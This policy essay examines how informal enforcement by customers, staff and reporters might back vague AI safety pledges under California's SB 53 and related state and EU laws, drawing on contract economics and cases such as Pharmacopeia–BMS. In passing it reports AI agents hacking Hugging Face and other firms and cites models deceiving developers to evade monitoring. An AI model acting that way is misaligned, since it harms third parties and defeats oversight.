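# Relational Contracting and the Informal Enforcement of Vague AI Safety Commitments

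## Self-written safety promises that the law now enforces

A safety framework is a document in which an artificial intelligence (AI) developer explains how it will assess and limit severe risks from its most capable models, such as help with building a biological weapon. Developers write their own frameworks and began publishing them as voluntary pledges in 2023. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish a framework and follow it. Their promises are now subject to formal enforcement, meaning sanctions from a court or regulator. But many are hedged commitments, which use phrases such as "appropriate safeguards" that leave the developer to judge what is required, so a government lawyer would find a breach hard to prove.

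Lawyers and economists have long studied agreements with this weakness. A relational contract is an understanding that each side keeps because it values the future relationship, not because a court would enforce it. A supplier who delivers shoddy parts may never face a lawsuit, but the buyer can take the next order elsewhere. Something similar might happen in AI if customers, investors, employees or journalists can punish a developer for breaking a safety promise when a prosecutor cannot. Punishment that people impose without a court is called informal enforcement. How much is left to informal enforcement depends on what developers have promised and on how the law treats those promises.

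### From pledge to statute

The nonprofit evaluator METR proposed frontier AI safety policies in 2023, and the first company published one that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish their own, and four more joined later. Twelve of them, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, had done so by the time of METR's comparison, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (December 2025).

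Most frameworks follow the same sequence. The developer describes a threat model, which is a plausible path from an AI system to a catastrophe, and derives a capability threshold from it. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology, for instance, if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats, compared with the tools they had in 2021. The developer then tests its models. A model that crosses the threshold needs stronger safeguards against misuse by customers and against theft of its weights, the numerical parameters that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. If the safeguards are not ready, many frameworks call for a halt. Of the twelve frameworks, METR counted nine with conditions for halting deployment and eight with conditions for halting development.

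California's lawmakers first passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have placed duties on developers, computing providers and auditors, and required the means to shut a model down completely. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 and commissioned an expert report, which favored transparency. The bills that later became law look much more like what the companies were already doing, a pattern that the Center for Strategic and International Studies' *Toward a Federal Framework* describes across several states. Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* calls it the first state statute aimed specifically at the safety of frontier AI,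 the most advanced general-purpose models.

### What SB 53 requires

The statute openly builds on the voluntary practice. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the statute, includes the legislature's finding that major developers had already made frameworks an industry best practice, but that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public.

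Coverage depends on computing power and revenue. A frontier model is a broadly capable model whose training used more than 10^26 computing operations, counting later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or started to. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Only large developers must have a framework. Smaller ones must still publish a basic report with each new model, report serious incidents and refrain from misleading statements about catastrophic risk. However, the section on civil penalties mentions only large developers.

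A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

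A large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" its framework. The statute lists ten topics the framework must address, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, the security of model weights and risks from the developer's internal use of its own models. Developers decide what to say on each topic. For example, a developer must describe how it sets thresholds, but the law doesn't specify any. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to put SB 53 into practice, explains that because companies hold much of the technical expertise, the law relies on them to design their own practices and disclose the evidence, and on government bodies to check.

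Some of that evidence reaches the public. When a large developer releases a new or substantially modified model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. It may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive material if it describes what it removed and why. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. Frontier developers must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days of discovering it, and must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The incident reports and internal-use assessments are exempt from public records requests. From 2027, the office will give the legislature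 and governor an annual report of anonymized, aggregated information about incidents.

The definition of an incident is also narrow. Theft of model weights or loss of control over a model counts only if it leads to death or bodily injury. Deceiving the developer to get around monitoring counts only if the model does it outside a test and in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that an OpenAI system carried out a hack in 2026 that SB 53 did not cover. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called that a mistake.

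Developers must review their frameworks at least once a year, and they can change them without getting approval or giving advance notice. After a material change, they have 30 days to publish the new version with a justification.

A separate provision forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and, for large developers, about whether they follow their frameworks. It exempts statements that are both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances, so an honest but careless claim can still break the law. The exemption covers only statements. If a developer sincerely and reasonably believed it was following its framework but was wrong, a literal reading would give it a defense for claiming compliance but not for failing to comply.

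A developer that breaks its own framework, makes a false statement, omits a required document or fails to report an incident faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. That maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million revenue threshold, and a much smaller share for the leading developers. The act contains no rule for counting violations, so a long-running failure could in principle cost more. Only California's attorney general can sue for the penalty. The act protects certain employees who report violations but does not let them collect the penalty.

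### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's law is similar to California's but stricter in some ways. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a framework must describe "in detail" how the developer handles the same ten topics. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, and the maximum penalty rises to $3 million after a first violation. The act rules out private lawsuits based on its provisions. According to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, and gives rulemaking power to a new office in the Department of Financial Services.

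Illinois went further with a law, signed on July 6, 2026, that is the first in any state to make large developers hire an independent auditor every year, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). CSIS found that California and New York had both considered compulsory outside assessment and dropped it. Under the engrossed bill, which predates enactment, the auditor sees unredacted material and describes any material departure from the law's requirements, and the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*). The law takes effect at the start of 2027, but the framework and audit duties do not begin until January 1, 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

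The European Union's AI Act imposes binding duties, and developers can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice or by other means. The European Commission can enforce these duties from August 2, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The code's safety chapter applies only to the few providers of the most advanced models, as the Commission's *GPAI code of practice* explains. Signatories commit to a "state-of-the-art" framework, as quoted in the *Overview*, and to measurable risk tiers, which SB 53 does not require. In early December 2026 the Commission was assessing replies from OpenAI and Anthropic about AI agents that had hacked Hugging Face and three other firms. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that investigations could open that month and lead to fines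 of up to 3% of yearly sales. The investigations may be the first serious use of the Commission's powers, though lawyers dispute whether the Act covers such cases, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026).

California's SB 53 is the only one of these three state laws in force at the end of 2026, and it may not last in its present form. The Trump administration wants a light federal law that would override state rules, and SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it.

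### What a court could test

SB 53 turns whatever the developer wrote into a legal duty, so the wording of each clause largely determines what the attorney general can prove. The version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework that METR excerpted in December 2025 contains both precise and hedged wording.

The precise clause reads, "SAG reviews and approves these threat models," where SAG is OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group. A court could test compliance with ordinary evidence by checking which threat models OpenAI relied on and whether minutes or messages show that the group reviewed and approved each one. OpenAI would breach the clause if any approval were missing, but a hasty approval would probably pass because the clause sets no standard for the quality of the review.

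Under the hedged clause, OpenAI may deploy a model that crosses the High threshold only with "robust and effective safeguards" that reduce the risk of severe harm sufficiently. A court could establish that OpenAI had classified a model as High and then released it with no safeguards. In any less extreme case, the attorney general would struggle to prove a violation, because the clause contains no number and no reference test. Experts for the state would testify that the remaining risk was too high, experts for OpenAI would disagree, and the judge would have to supply the missing standard. Courts do this in other fields, such as negligence law, where they decide whether someone took reasonable care. But those cases usually start from an injury that has already happened, and judges can often draw on settled professional custom. Frontier AI safety is only a few years old and has had little time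 to develop such custom.

Amazon's framework is even looser. When a model crosses a critical threshold, "the development team will apply appropriate safeguards." Adding numbers doesn't remove the vagueness by itself, since xAI's document outlines quantitative thresholds and metrics that the company "may utilize".

Economists who study contracts call conduct *observable* if the people affected can see and judge it, and *verifiable* if somebody can prove it to a court at acceptable cost. Conduct is often one without the other, and the OpenAI clauses include examples of both kinds. The advisory group's approval is verifiable, since the attorney general could demand the records in a lawsuit, but customers and reporters cannot observe it unless OpenAI publishes the record or somebody leaks it. Whether the safeguards suffice is hard to verify but partly observable. Outside researchers can try to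 get dangerous help from the released model, evaluators can compare it with rival products, and employees may know which tests the company cut short. Informal enforcement can add the most in this second case, where people can form a sound judgment that they could not prove in court.

Developers can have good reason to hedge. Microsoft defends the qualitative thresholds in its framework because the science of assessing these risks is young and the models differ. A precise promise about a poorly understood danger may turn out to require the wrong thing. But the new laws also reward hedging for self-interested reasons, since a company that faces penalties for breaking its own framework lowers its exposure by promising less or promising it vaguely. This incentive is inferred from the structure of the statutes, not a documented motive. Regulators could push for more detail, and Singer, Ziosi and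 colleagues list the level of detail in frameworks among the choices California still has to make.

### The argument in six premises

Contract theorists developed the idea of informal enforcement mainly for parties who deal with each other repeatedly. A safety framework is a promise to the public, so applying the idea to one requires several inferences, any of which could be wrong. The claim is that a developer will honor a hedged commitment, even though no court could enforce it, if the following premises hold.

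1. **Outsiders can see safety conduct that a court could not verify.** "Outsiders" here means people outside the courtroom, including the developer's own staff. Published risk summaries help them. Confidential incident reports do not.

2. **They broadly agree on what the vague term requires.** If half the experts consider a safeguard sufficient and half do not, a developer can shrug off the criticism, and it cannot tell in advance which conduct will bring trouble.

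3. **Some of them can impose a cost.** Disapproval alone is not enough. Someone has to be able to cancel a contract, resign, sell shares or otherwise take away something the developer wants.

4. **The cost exceeds the gain from a lapse.** The gain might be a release some weeks ahead of a rival, which can be worth far more than the largest fine in SB 53.

5. **Legal duty does not displace this pressure.** Customers and journalists might stop watching once they believe that the state is doing it for them, and a developer might come to treat avoiding a fine as all that anyone can ask.

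6. **The developer cannot escape by rewriting the promise.** SB 53 lets it do so at any time, provided that it publishes the new text and a justification within 30 days.

Informal pressure could prevent gross lapses but miss finer ones, because experts who disagree about whether a set of safeguards is sufficient may still agree that releasing a dangerous model with none is a breach. The incentive to keep a commitment can also change from one release to the next. A developer with a comfortable lead loses little by waiting for better safeguards, while one that is falling behind may decide that a month's delay would hurt it more than any loss of trust.

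## When a promise holds without a court

Businesses often rely on promises they don't intend to enforce in court. *Non-Contractual Relations in Business* (Macaulay, 1963) reported on interviews with 68 businessmen and lawyers from 43 companies and six law firms, most of them in Wisconsin. Buyers and sellers often exchanged order forms with contradictory fine print and filed them without reading the back. One packaging manufacturer audited a sample of its orders from 1953 to 1956 and found that roughly 60% to 75% of them, depending on the year, had no agreed terms or no binding contract.

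Even clear legal rights often went unused. Macaulay asked ten purchasing agents about cancellations, and all expected that they could cancel an order if they paid the seller's major expenses, although the law also entitled the seller to its lost profit. None of the 12 purchasing agents and ten sales managers he asked about lawsuits had ever been in a contract case that went through trial. One agent said that a man who wants to stay in business has to "behave decently" and not run to lawyers.

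Sellers had other reasons to perform. A disappointed buyer could place the next order elsewhere and complain to other buyers at trade association meetings. Some industrial buyers sent report cards to their suppliers' top management, who could put pressure on the staff responsible.

These sanctions worked partly because buyers could usually tell whether they had received what they ordered. Most products were standardized or made to written tolerances, and buyers could test them. Macaulay noted that manufacturers seldom dealt in matters of taste or judgment, where people can disagree in good faith. Two of the professionals he interviewed blamed most contract disputes on ambiguous specifications. Buyers also limited the damage from a default by ordering the same part from two suppliers. Safeguards against the misuse of an AI model are much harder to test than a machine part, and having a second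 AI supplier would not limit the damage if the first contributed to a catastrophe.

### The self-enforcement condition

Economists later worked out when this kind of promise should hold. In *A Theory of Self-Enforcing Agreements* (Telser, 1980), a party abandons an agreement only if the immediate gain from stopping exceeds the expected present value of continuing. Present value is what future money is worth today, discounted for the wait and the chance that it never arrives.

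A firm therefore needs something to lose. *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (Klein and Leffler, 1981) considers a firm that promises high quality to customers who cannot check it before they buy. It assumes that if the firm cheats one customer, all the others find out and stop buying. Even then, the firm will cheat if its price only just covers its costs, because the lost sales would have earned it no profit. The promise holds only if customers pay a premium large enough that the profits from future sales are worth more to the firm than what it would gain by cheating once.

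Money that the firm has spent on its brand also makes its promises more credible, because the brand is worth little once customers have left. Equipment that the firm could resell adds much less credibility. By the same reasoning, a data center that an AI developer could lease to someone else does little to make its promises credible, while a reputation for safety that wins it government contracts does more.

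*On the Determinants and Consequences of Informal Contracting* (Gil and Zanarone, 2015) sets out a general version in which two parties deal with each other indefinitely. It relies on earlier work, including a 2003 paper by the economist Jonathan Levin, which showed that the best informal agreement can have the same terms in every period if the parties can pay each other freely and don't mind risk. This makes the arithmetic much simpler, because we can compare one gain today with the same loss in each later year.

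Suppose a developer earns C each year if it keeps its promise. If it breaks the promise, it earns a larger amount, D, this year, but only P in every later year, because people trust it less. Its gain from breaking the promise is B = D − C, and its loss in each later year is L = C − P.

A dollar next year is worth less to the developer than a dollar today. Call its value δ (delta), a number between 0 and 1. A dollar in two years is then worth δ², and a dollar every year from next year onward is worth δ + δ² + δ³ and so on, which adds up to δ/(1−δ). The developer keeps its promise if

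B ≤ L × δ/(1−δ).

Gibbons and Henderson (2012), in *Relational Contracts and Organizational Capabilities*, give the same condition with an interest rate in place of δ. It assumes that everybody sees the lapse and recognizes it as one. Neither is safe to assume about an AI safety commitment, so two probabilities have to go in. Let s be the chance that outsiders see the lapse, and a the chance that, having seen it, they agree that it was a breach. If either fails, the developer loses nothing. The self-enforcement condition becomes

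B ≤ s × a × L × δ/(1−δ).

The two probabilities adapt Gibbons and Henderson's equation to safety promises and are not in the original. In a related footnote, Klein and Leffler accept that cheating is more profitable when customers communicate imperfectly.

### An invented example

In a hypothetical example, a developer has promised safeguards that are not ready, and releasing its model without them would earn it an extra $400 million. If outsiders conclude that it broke its promise, it will lose $100 million a year, starting next year. With a discount factor δ of 0.9, the present value of that loss is 100 × 0.9/0.1, or $900 million. The developer would keep its promise if it were certain to be caught, but it weighs the $400 million against the expected loss, which is smaller if it might not be caught.

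| Situation | s | a | δ | Expected loss | Does the promise hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precise clause | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.9 | $486m | Yes |
| Vague clause | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.9 | $270m | No |
| Vague clause, closer scrutiny | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 | $405m | Just |
| Certain detection and agreement, less weight on the future | 1 | 1 | 0.7 | $233m | No |

Closer scrutiny makes the developer keep to the vague clause here, but only because half of the observers' verdicts go against the developer. If that share, a, fell below about 0.44, the developer would lapse even if outsiders saw everything it did.

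In the table, the precise clause and the vague clause have the same chance of detection, but real clauses may differ. For instance, outsiders rarely see whether OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has approved a threat model. With s at 0.3 and a at 0.9, the expected loss on such a clause is $243 million, less than for the vague clause under ordinary scrutiny. A legal duty to disclose would raise s and could therefore strengthen informal enforcement, which is the idea behind braiding. Watson (2021), in *Theoretical Foundations of Relational Incentive Contracts*, observes that almost all contracts combine outside enforcement with self-enforcement.

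### What the condition leaves out

The condition assumes that punishment begins a year after the lapse. If outsiders need two more years to find out, the expected loss from breaking the precise clause drops from $486 million to $394 million, and the developer lapses. A leak three years after a release may still embarrass the company, but the prospect of it would have had little influence on the decision.

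It also leaves out false alarms. Critics will sometimes condemn a developer that kept its word, so complying doesn't guarantee that a developer avoids punishment. Suppose a developer faces a 30% chance of punishment if it lapses on the vague clause and a 10% chance if it complies. The lapse adds only 20 percentage points of risk, so the deterrent is worth $180 million, not $270 million.

The temptation to break a promise also changes over time. Gibbons and Henderson extend their model to fluctuating payoffs and find that cooperation can last for years and then end when one temptation is unusually large. They cite a study of foreign-owned oil assets in 161 countries between 1960 and 2006, in which governments were more likely to nationalize when oil prices were high. Parties can also adjust by cooperating less for a while. Colluding firms seem to do this in booms, when undercutting the others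 is most profitable, and their profit margins shrink. A developer might similarly run its full set of tests in a quiet quarter and a shorter set when a rival is about to release a model.

Outsiders may not know how much a developer stands to lose by breaking a promise. *Relational Contracts and the Value of Relationships* (2012) studies an employer whose workers cannot see how good her alternatives are. If she has the bargaining power, she wants to win workers' trust in her promises of payment by making her alternatives look worse than they are, and then to break those promises. An AI developer has a similar reason to exaggerate how much it depends on public trust.

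The yearly loss from breaking a promise depends on how many people respond. In one version of Gil and Zanarone's model, which follows Levin's work, a party that cheats one partner loses all of them, so it has much more to lose. Levin compared promises to a whole workforce with promises to individual employees and found that the collective kind may motivate people more but is harder to change. A published safety framework resembles a collective promise, and a developer that revises it for good reasons may still look as if it is backing out.

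Some people also keep promises when they could profit by cheating. Klein and Leffler assume that managers place no value on honesty for its own sake, which is probably too pessimistic. Gilson, Sabel and Scott (2010), in *Braiding*, cite experiments in which about half the subjects passed up a profitable chance to cheat even though nobody could punish them. But those subjects were deciding for themselves, with no investors to answer to and no competitor about to overtake them.

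The evidence for the basic condition is reasonably good where parties deal with each other directly. Research that Gibbons and Henderson cite found that suppliers in Vietnam in the mid-1990s gave more trade credit to buyers who had few other suppliers nearby and so had more to lose by not paying. Gil and Zanarone reviewed studies of film exhibition, franchising, procurement and other trades and found support for most of their model's predictions, though they called systematic evidence on informal contracts scarce. These results may not carry over to promises made to the general public.

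### Whether people understand the promise in the same way

Gibbons and Henderson separate two problems that any relational contract has to solve. Other people must believe the promise (credibility) and understand it (clarity). Most of the self-enforcement condition concerns credibility, and clarity enters through *a*, the chance that observers agree on what counts as a breach.

They illustrate the clarity problem with the Swiss bank Credit Suisse, which bought the American investment bank First Boston. In the first two years after the takeover, the whole industry did badly, and the American bankers received low bonuses, similar to those at other firms. In the third year their bank improved but still trailed its competitors. Credit Suisse raised bonuses, but not to the level its competitors were paying, and many prominent bankers left.

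The bankers had understood the policy as "match the market" and the Swiss as "pay for performance". Neither phrase is especially vague. Both readings led to the same bonuses in the first two years, so nobody noticed the disagreement until it was expensive. The same could happen with "appropriate safeguards". A developer and its critics may seem to agree for years, and discover that they meant different things only when a model is dangerous enough to test the phrase.

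Some promises are unclear because nobody can list the right actions in advance. At Toyota, a worker who sees a problem can pull a cord that alerts a supervisor and may stop the whole assembly line. The rule is simple, but workers and supervisors must also agree on which problems justify a pull and what happens to someone who pulls the cord by mistake. Otherwise, workers may never pull it for fear of punishment, or may pull it to avoid work. Similarly, if a company promises to halt deployment when safeguards are not ready, staff need to know which test results are bad enough to stop a release and whether raising a false alarm will damage their careers.

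People usually develop this understanding through experience. In an essay on the clarity problem, Robert Gibbons recalls that the economist Oliver Williamson once suggested thinking of relational contracts as "deals that start when you sign them." Gibbons and Henderson describe laboratory games in which pairs of players had to invent a shared code. Although players had no reason to deceive each other, some pairs took longer than others, and different pairs ended up with different codes. Learning is harder when interests conflict, because each side may suspect that an apparent misunderstanding is an attempt to cheat.

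Vagueness therefore weakens informal enforcement as well as formal. Gilson and colleagues point out that a bad reputation deters people only if others can see who was at fault, and for that they need a shared expectation of what performance requires. Experts who would disagree in court about OpenAI's safeguards will probably disagree in the newspapers too. But outsiders, unlike a judge, can act on a strong suspicion. A hospital that doubts a developer's safety testing can buy from a competitor without proving anything.

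A developer can also make its promise clearer through its actions. The American manufacturer Lincoln Electric had long paid its Cleveland workers large discretionary bonuses. When losses at new overseas operations put the whole company in the red, Lincoln had to decide for the first time whether a fair bonus depended on Cleveland's profits or the whole company's. It chose Cleveland's and borrowed money to pay the bonuses. Similarly, an AI developer that delayed a profitable release because of a doubtful test result would show outsiders how it interprets its own framework and give them a standard to hold it to next time.

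### Mistakes and forgiveness

Even observers who agree on the standard will sometimes misjudge the facts. Gilson and colleagues explain why this causes problems for tit-for-tat, a simple strategy in which each party cooperates until the other cheats, and then cheats in return. If one party mistakes an honest error for cheating and retaliates, the other retaliates in turn, and the two can go on punishing each other until another mistake happens to restore cooperation. More forgiving strategies, which let some apparent cheating go unpunished, do better when actions are hard to read.

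Many AI safety incidents are ambiguous. A user who gets dangerous instructions out of a model may have exposed a neglected safeguard, or may have found a weakness that careful testing would have missed. If customers left after every such incident, careful developers would lose business along with careless ones, and would have less reason to be careful.

But forgiveness weakens the deterrent. In the invented example, the precise clause still holds if outsiders overlook one breach in six, which leaves an expected loss of $405 million, but it fails if they overlook one in five. The deterrent weakens more if customers come back after three years, because the loss is then worth only $244 million even when detection is certain.

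Gilson and colleagues argue that forgiveness is less risky when one has independent reasons to trust the other side. Customers might reasonably be more patient with a developer that reported its own failure than with one whose failure was leaked.

### The last period and the race for a lead

Klein and Leffler point out that no premium can guarantee quality in the last period of a firm's life. Suppose customers know a firm will close at the end of 2030. It will have no later sales to lose, so it will cheat in 2030. Customers who foresee this will refuse to pay for quality that year, so the firm has nothing to lose by cheating in 2029 either. The same reasoning applies to 2028 and every earlier year, so customers never begin to trust the firm.

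This unraveling requires a known end date. If customers know only that the firm will not last forever, some will get cheated, but buying can still be worthwhile on average and the premium can keep most firms honest. Gibbons and Henderson cite a supporting laboratory experiment in which players cooperated more when another round of the game was more likely.

A race for a decisive lead could act like a final period whose date is unknown. Suppose a developer believes that the first company to build a sufficiently capable AI system will stay ahead permanently. The winner might no longer need anyone's trust, and the losers might have no business left to protect. If the developer values money next year 5% less than money today, and sees a one-in-four chance each year that the race will end, its δ is 0.95 × 0.75, or about 0.71. That is close to the value at which even certain punishment failed in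 the example. Even a patient developer can have a δ this low if it expects that the penalty may never arrive. The race also increases the gain from a lapse, since an early release might decide who wins.

A developer that expects steady growth has the opposite incentive. Klein and Leffler note that a growing firm needs a smaller premium to stay honest, because it has more future business to lose. If the $100 million yearly loss in the example grew by 5% a year, its present value would be about $1.64 billion with δ at 0.9, and even the vague clause would hold. Whether a promise holds therefore depends largely on whether the developer expects a growing market that several companies share or a prize for whoever finishes first.

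*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models a race between two developers for a prize. In each round, a developer either follows safety precautions, which cost money and slow it down, or skips them. The first to finish takes the prize, but a developer that skipped precautions may suffer a disaster and lose all its gains. The paper concentrates on short races, where the prize is much larger than any income along the way. In its illustrations, the prize is worth 25 times the total market income from 100 rounds.

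If skipping precautions makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, unsafe conduct prevails in the model whenever the chance of disaster is below about 78%. Between 33% and 78%, the developers would do better if both were careful, but competition pushes them to skip precautions. Below 33%, unsafe conduct is better for the developers as a group, but this result leaves out any harm a disaster would do to the public.

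Han and colleagues then let the developers promise each other to follow precautions, with sanctions for breaking the promise. In the middle range, this produced more safe conduct than punishing all unsafe behavior. But the developers in their model can always tell when a rival has broken its promise, and they never disagree about what the precautions require, so s and a both equal 1. The sanction also slows the offender during the race, whereas lost customers may not hurt a real developer until after it has won the race.

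## Braiding: how formal terms can support informal enforcement

Unlike the developers in Han and colleagues' model, firms that invent something together often cannot tell whether a partner is keeping its promises. A drug company whose partner reports poor results may not know whether the partner worked hard on a bad idea or put its best chemists on another project. Gilson and colleagues studied contracts between firms in this position. The firms accept a legal duty to share information about the work but leave the work itself to informal enforcement, a technique Gilson and colleagues call *braiding*.

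### Why rules, standards and reputation can all fail

Contract scholars call precise terms rules and vague ones standards. A judge can check compliance with a rule fairly easily but has to decide what a standard requires, as with OpenAI's two clauses. Gilson and colleagues explain that the judge does this by picking a proxy, something measurable that stands in for what the parties cared about, and that every proxy is imperfect. But standards have one advantage, because the judge applies them after the event, knowing things that nobody knew when the parties signed.

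Rules and standards both work less well when the future is hard to predict. Gilson, Sabel and Scott (2013), in *Contract and Innovation*, borrow a distinction from the economist Frank Knight. Risk concerns events whose probability people can estimate, and uncertainty concerns events whose probability they can't estimate, or that they don't know are possible. A firm insuring houses against fire faces mostly risk, and one developing a new type of drug faces a great deal of uncertainty. Rules written under uncertainty often turn out to require the wrong thing, and whichever firm benefits can demand a high price for changing them. With a standard, the judge may choose a bad proxy, and the firm that has to perform will favor the reading that costs it least. Firms that foresee these problems invest less.

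Informal enforcement has trouble here too. It works best when the same people repeatedly do the same things with each other, because lapses are then easy to recognize and the parties can forgive an occasional misreading. But strangers attempting something new may be unable to tell what the other side is doing at all, and Gilson and colleagues expect retaliation to escalate until the relationship breaks down. Employees can make this worse, since a manager on an annual bonus may cheat a partner this year even if the partner's retaliation will cost the firm more later.

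### How braiding works

At the start, the partners have little reason to trust each other and would lose little by parting, so they rely on the law. The contract requires each firm to provide certain kinds of information at set intervals and in roughly agreed detail. A court can enforce this requirement because a missing report or a locked laboratory is easy to prove. Neither firm promises that the research will succeed, and either can usually leave in the early stages.

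Through this exchange of information, each firm then learns how capable and honest the other is. Capability matters because a well-meaning partner with weak chemists can contribute little. Each firm also sees how the other behaves when a result is embarrassing or a plan has to change.

Meanwhile, switching costs rise, meaning that it becomes harder to find another partner that can do and learn as much as the present one. A replacement brought in after two years of joint work would have to catch up on everything the partners know about the project and each other. Each firm therefore has more to lose if the other leaves, which gives both a reason to honor the parts of the deal that nobody could write down in advance, such as how hard to work on a difficult problem.

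The self-enforcement condition helps explain why the firms need both kinds of enforcement. Suppose one firm could make $5 million by secretly selling its partner's findings, and the partner has a 70% chance of noticing the sale and recognizing it as a betrayal. If replacing the partner would cost $1 million in the first month, the expected loss from cheating is only $700,000, and the firm will cheat unless the law deters it. If, two years later, replacing the partner would cost $10 million, the expected loss is $7 million, which is enough to keep the firm honest without a court. These figures are invented, but Gilson and colleagues also expect formal enforcement to matter first and informal enforcement later.

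The parties to a braided contract build trust as they go, whereas earlier theorists mostly treated trust as something parties either bring to a deal or lack. Building trust gradually is safer than committing first, because a firm that cannot leave is easy to exploit. Members of a Japanese *keiretsu*, a group of companies that own shares in one another, traditionally committed first. By the late 1980s, Toyota had decided that it needed its own electronics expertise to monitor Denso, its main supplier of electronic parts. In the United States, a lawyer who helped set up a joint venture based on long-term commitments later called it a "haven for shirkers", because idle employees had transferred there expecting to go unnoticed. Gilson and colleagues admit that the American evidence is anecdotal and that their comparison with Japan is speculative.

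### The Pharmacopeia and Bristol-Myers Squibb agreement

The main example is a 1997 contract between Pharmacopeia, a small drug-discovery company, and Bristol-Myers Squibb (BMS), a large one. The two agreed to search for promising compounds together for three years, with an option to extend for two more, and BMS would pay for the research. Nobody could specify in advance which compounds they would find, so the contract focused on how they would work.

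A Research Steering Committee with three members from each company met every quarter. It approved an annual research plan, measured progress against benchmarks and chose which compounds to pursue. Each company had to make "reasonable efforts" to carry out its share of the plan, which is as vague as many promises in AI safety frameworks. But each also had duties that are much easier to check. It had to send the committee quarterly reports, disclose all its inventions, let the other company visit its laboratory, and allow inspection of its data and research materials.

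The committee could act only by unanimous agreement. If its members disagreed, the question went to a senior vice president at each company, and then to the two chief executives. If they also failed to agree, BMS could stop funding the research, though it had to pay a termination fee. Either company could also terminate if the other broke the contract or became insolvent.

Requiring unanimity lets one skeptic delay a decision until the enthusiasts produce better evidence. Escalation discourages stubbornness because few managers want to bring a petty quarrel to an impatient boss. Gilson and colleagues compare the arrangement to a referee who can clear up a misunderstanding before anyone retaliates. If the project goes badly, the arrangement also gives the head of BMS good information for deciding whether to withdraw, and gives the head of Pharmacopeia some assurance that the decision will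 not be arbitrary.

Success would have brought different problems if the contract had not settled who could sell the resulting drugs. Each company would have grown more nervous as the research went better, and might have hidden findings to use in bargaining. So the contract gave BMS a license to develop the compounds in return for royalties. If BMS dropped a product or did not pursue it diligently, Pharmacopeia could end the licenses and seek an exclusive license to the BMS technology it needed. Conventional enforceable terms could govern this stage because the companies would by then know what they had found. Gilson and colleagues think it is important to keep the two stages apart so that hard bargaining over sales doesn't spoil the open exchange during research.

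They chose this contract because it shows the essential features clearly, and they call it "prototypical, not representative", as a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin. They also concede that their explanation of its design is a "just-so story", since such terms probably developed gradually. We can learn from the contract's text how its parts fit together, but not whether the chemists at the two companies came to trust each other.

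### What a court should punish

Braiding depends on courts enforcing only some promises. Under low-powered enforcement, a court punishes only a provable refusal to collaborate or share information as promised. Under high-powered enforcement, it grants full legal remedies when a party fails to perform as specified.

*Eli Lilly v. Emisphere*, which a federal court in Indiana decided in 2006, illustrates the difference. In 1997 the two companies agreed to work on "carrier" molecules that would let patients swallow protein drugs, which digestion normally breaks down. Emisphere claimed that in 2000 Lilly began using its carriers in secret research on proteins outside the joint project, and that Lilly employees on the joint project passed confidential information to the secret team.

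Gilson and colleagues explain that the court had three main options. It could have told Emisphere to sue for patent infringement, which would probably have left the company without a remedy. It could have held Lilly to a promise to produce a successful carrier and awarded damages for the failure. Instead, it ruled that Lilly had broken the contract by using shared information for purposes the partners had not agreed to. The judge did not have to decide whether Lilly had put enough effort into the joint research, or whether the research should have succeeded.

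"Low-powered" describes the type of obligation the court enforces, not the size of the penalty. Lilly forfeited its investment in the joint project, and a party that cheats blatantly can lose a great deal.

When a firm fails to do promised preliminary work, Gilson and colleagues want the court to award reliance damages, which repay what the other side spent because it relied on the promise. They oppose expectation damages, which would also cover the profit that side hoped to make. A court applied this distinction in 2002 in a dispute between Swatch and Matterhorn, a prospective franchisee. The two had agreed to explore up to 30 store sites, with Matterhorn investigating the locations and Swatch diligently processing its applications. Swatch delayed several applications and wrongly rejected one. The court awarded Matterhorn what it had spent on the sites in question but refused its claim for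 lost profits.

The larger award would threaten the exchange of information. A company that might owe its partner's lost profits if a project failed would have good reason to hide bad results and avoid asking for a change of plan. This is one way crowding out could occur, and in laboratory experiments, formal penalties have often weakened cooperation.

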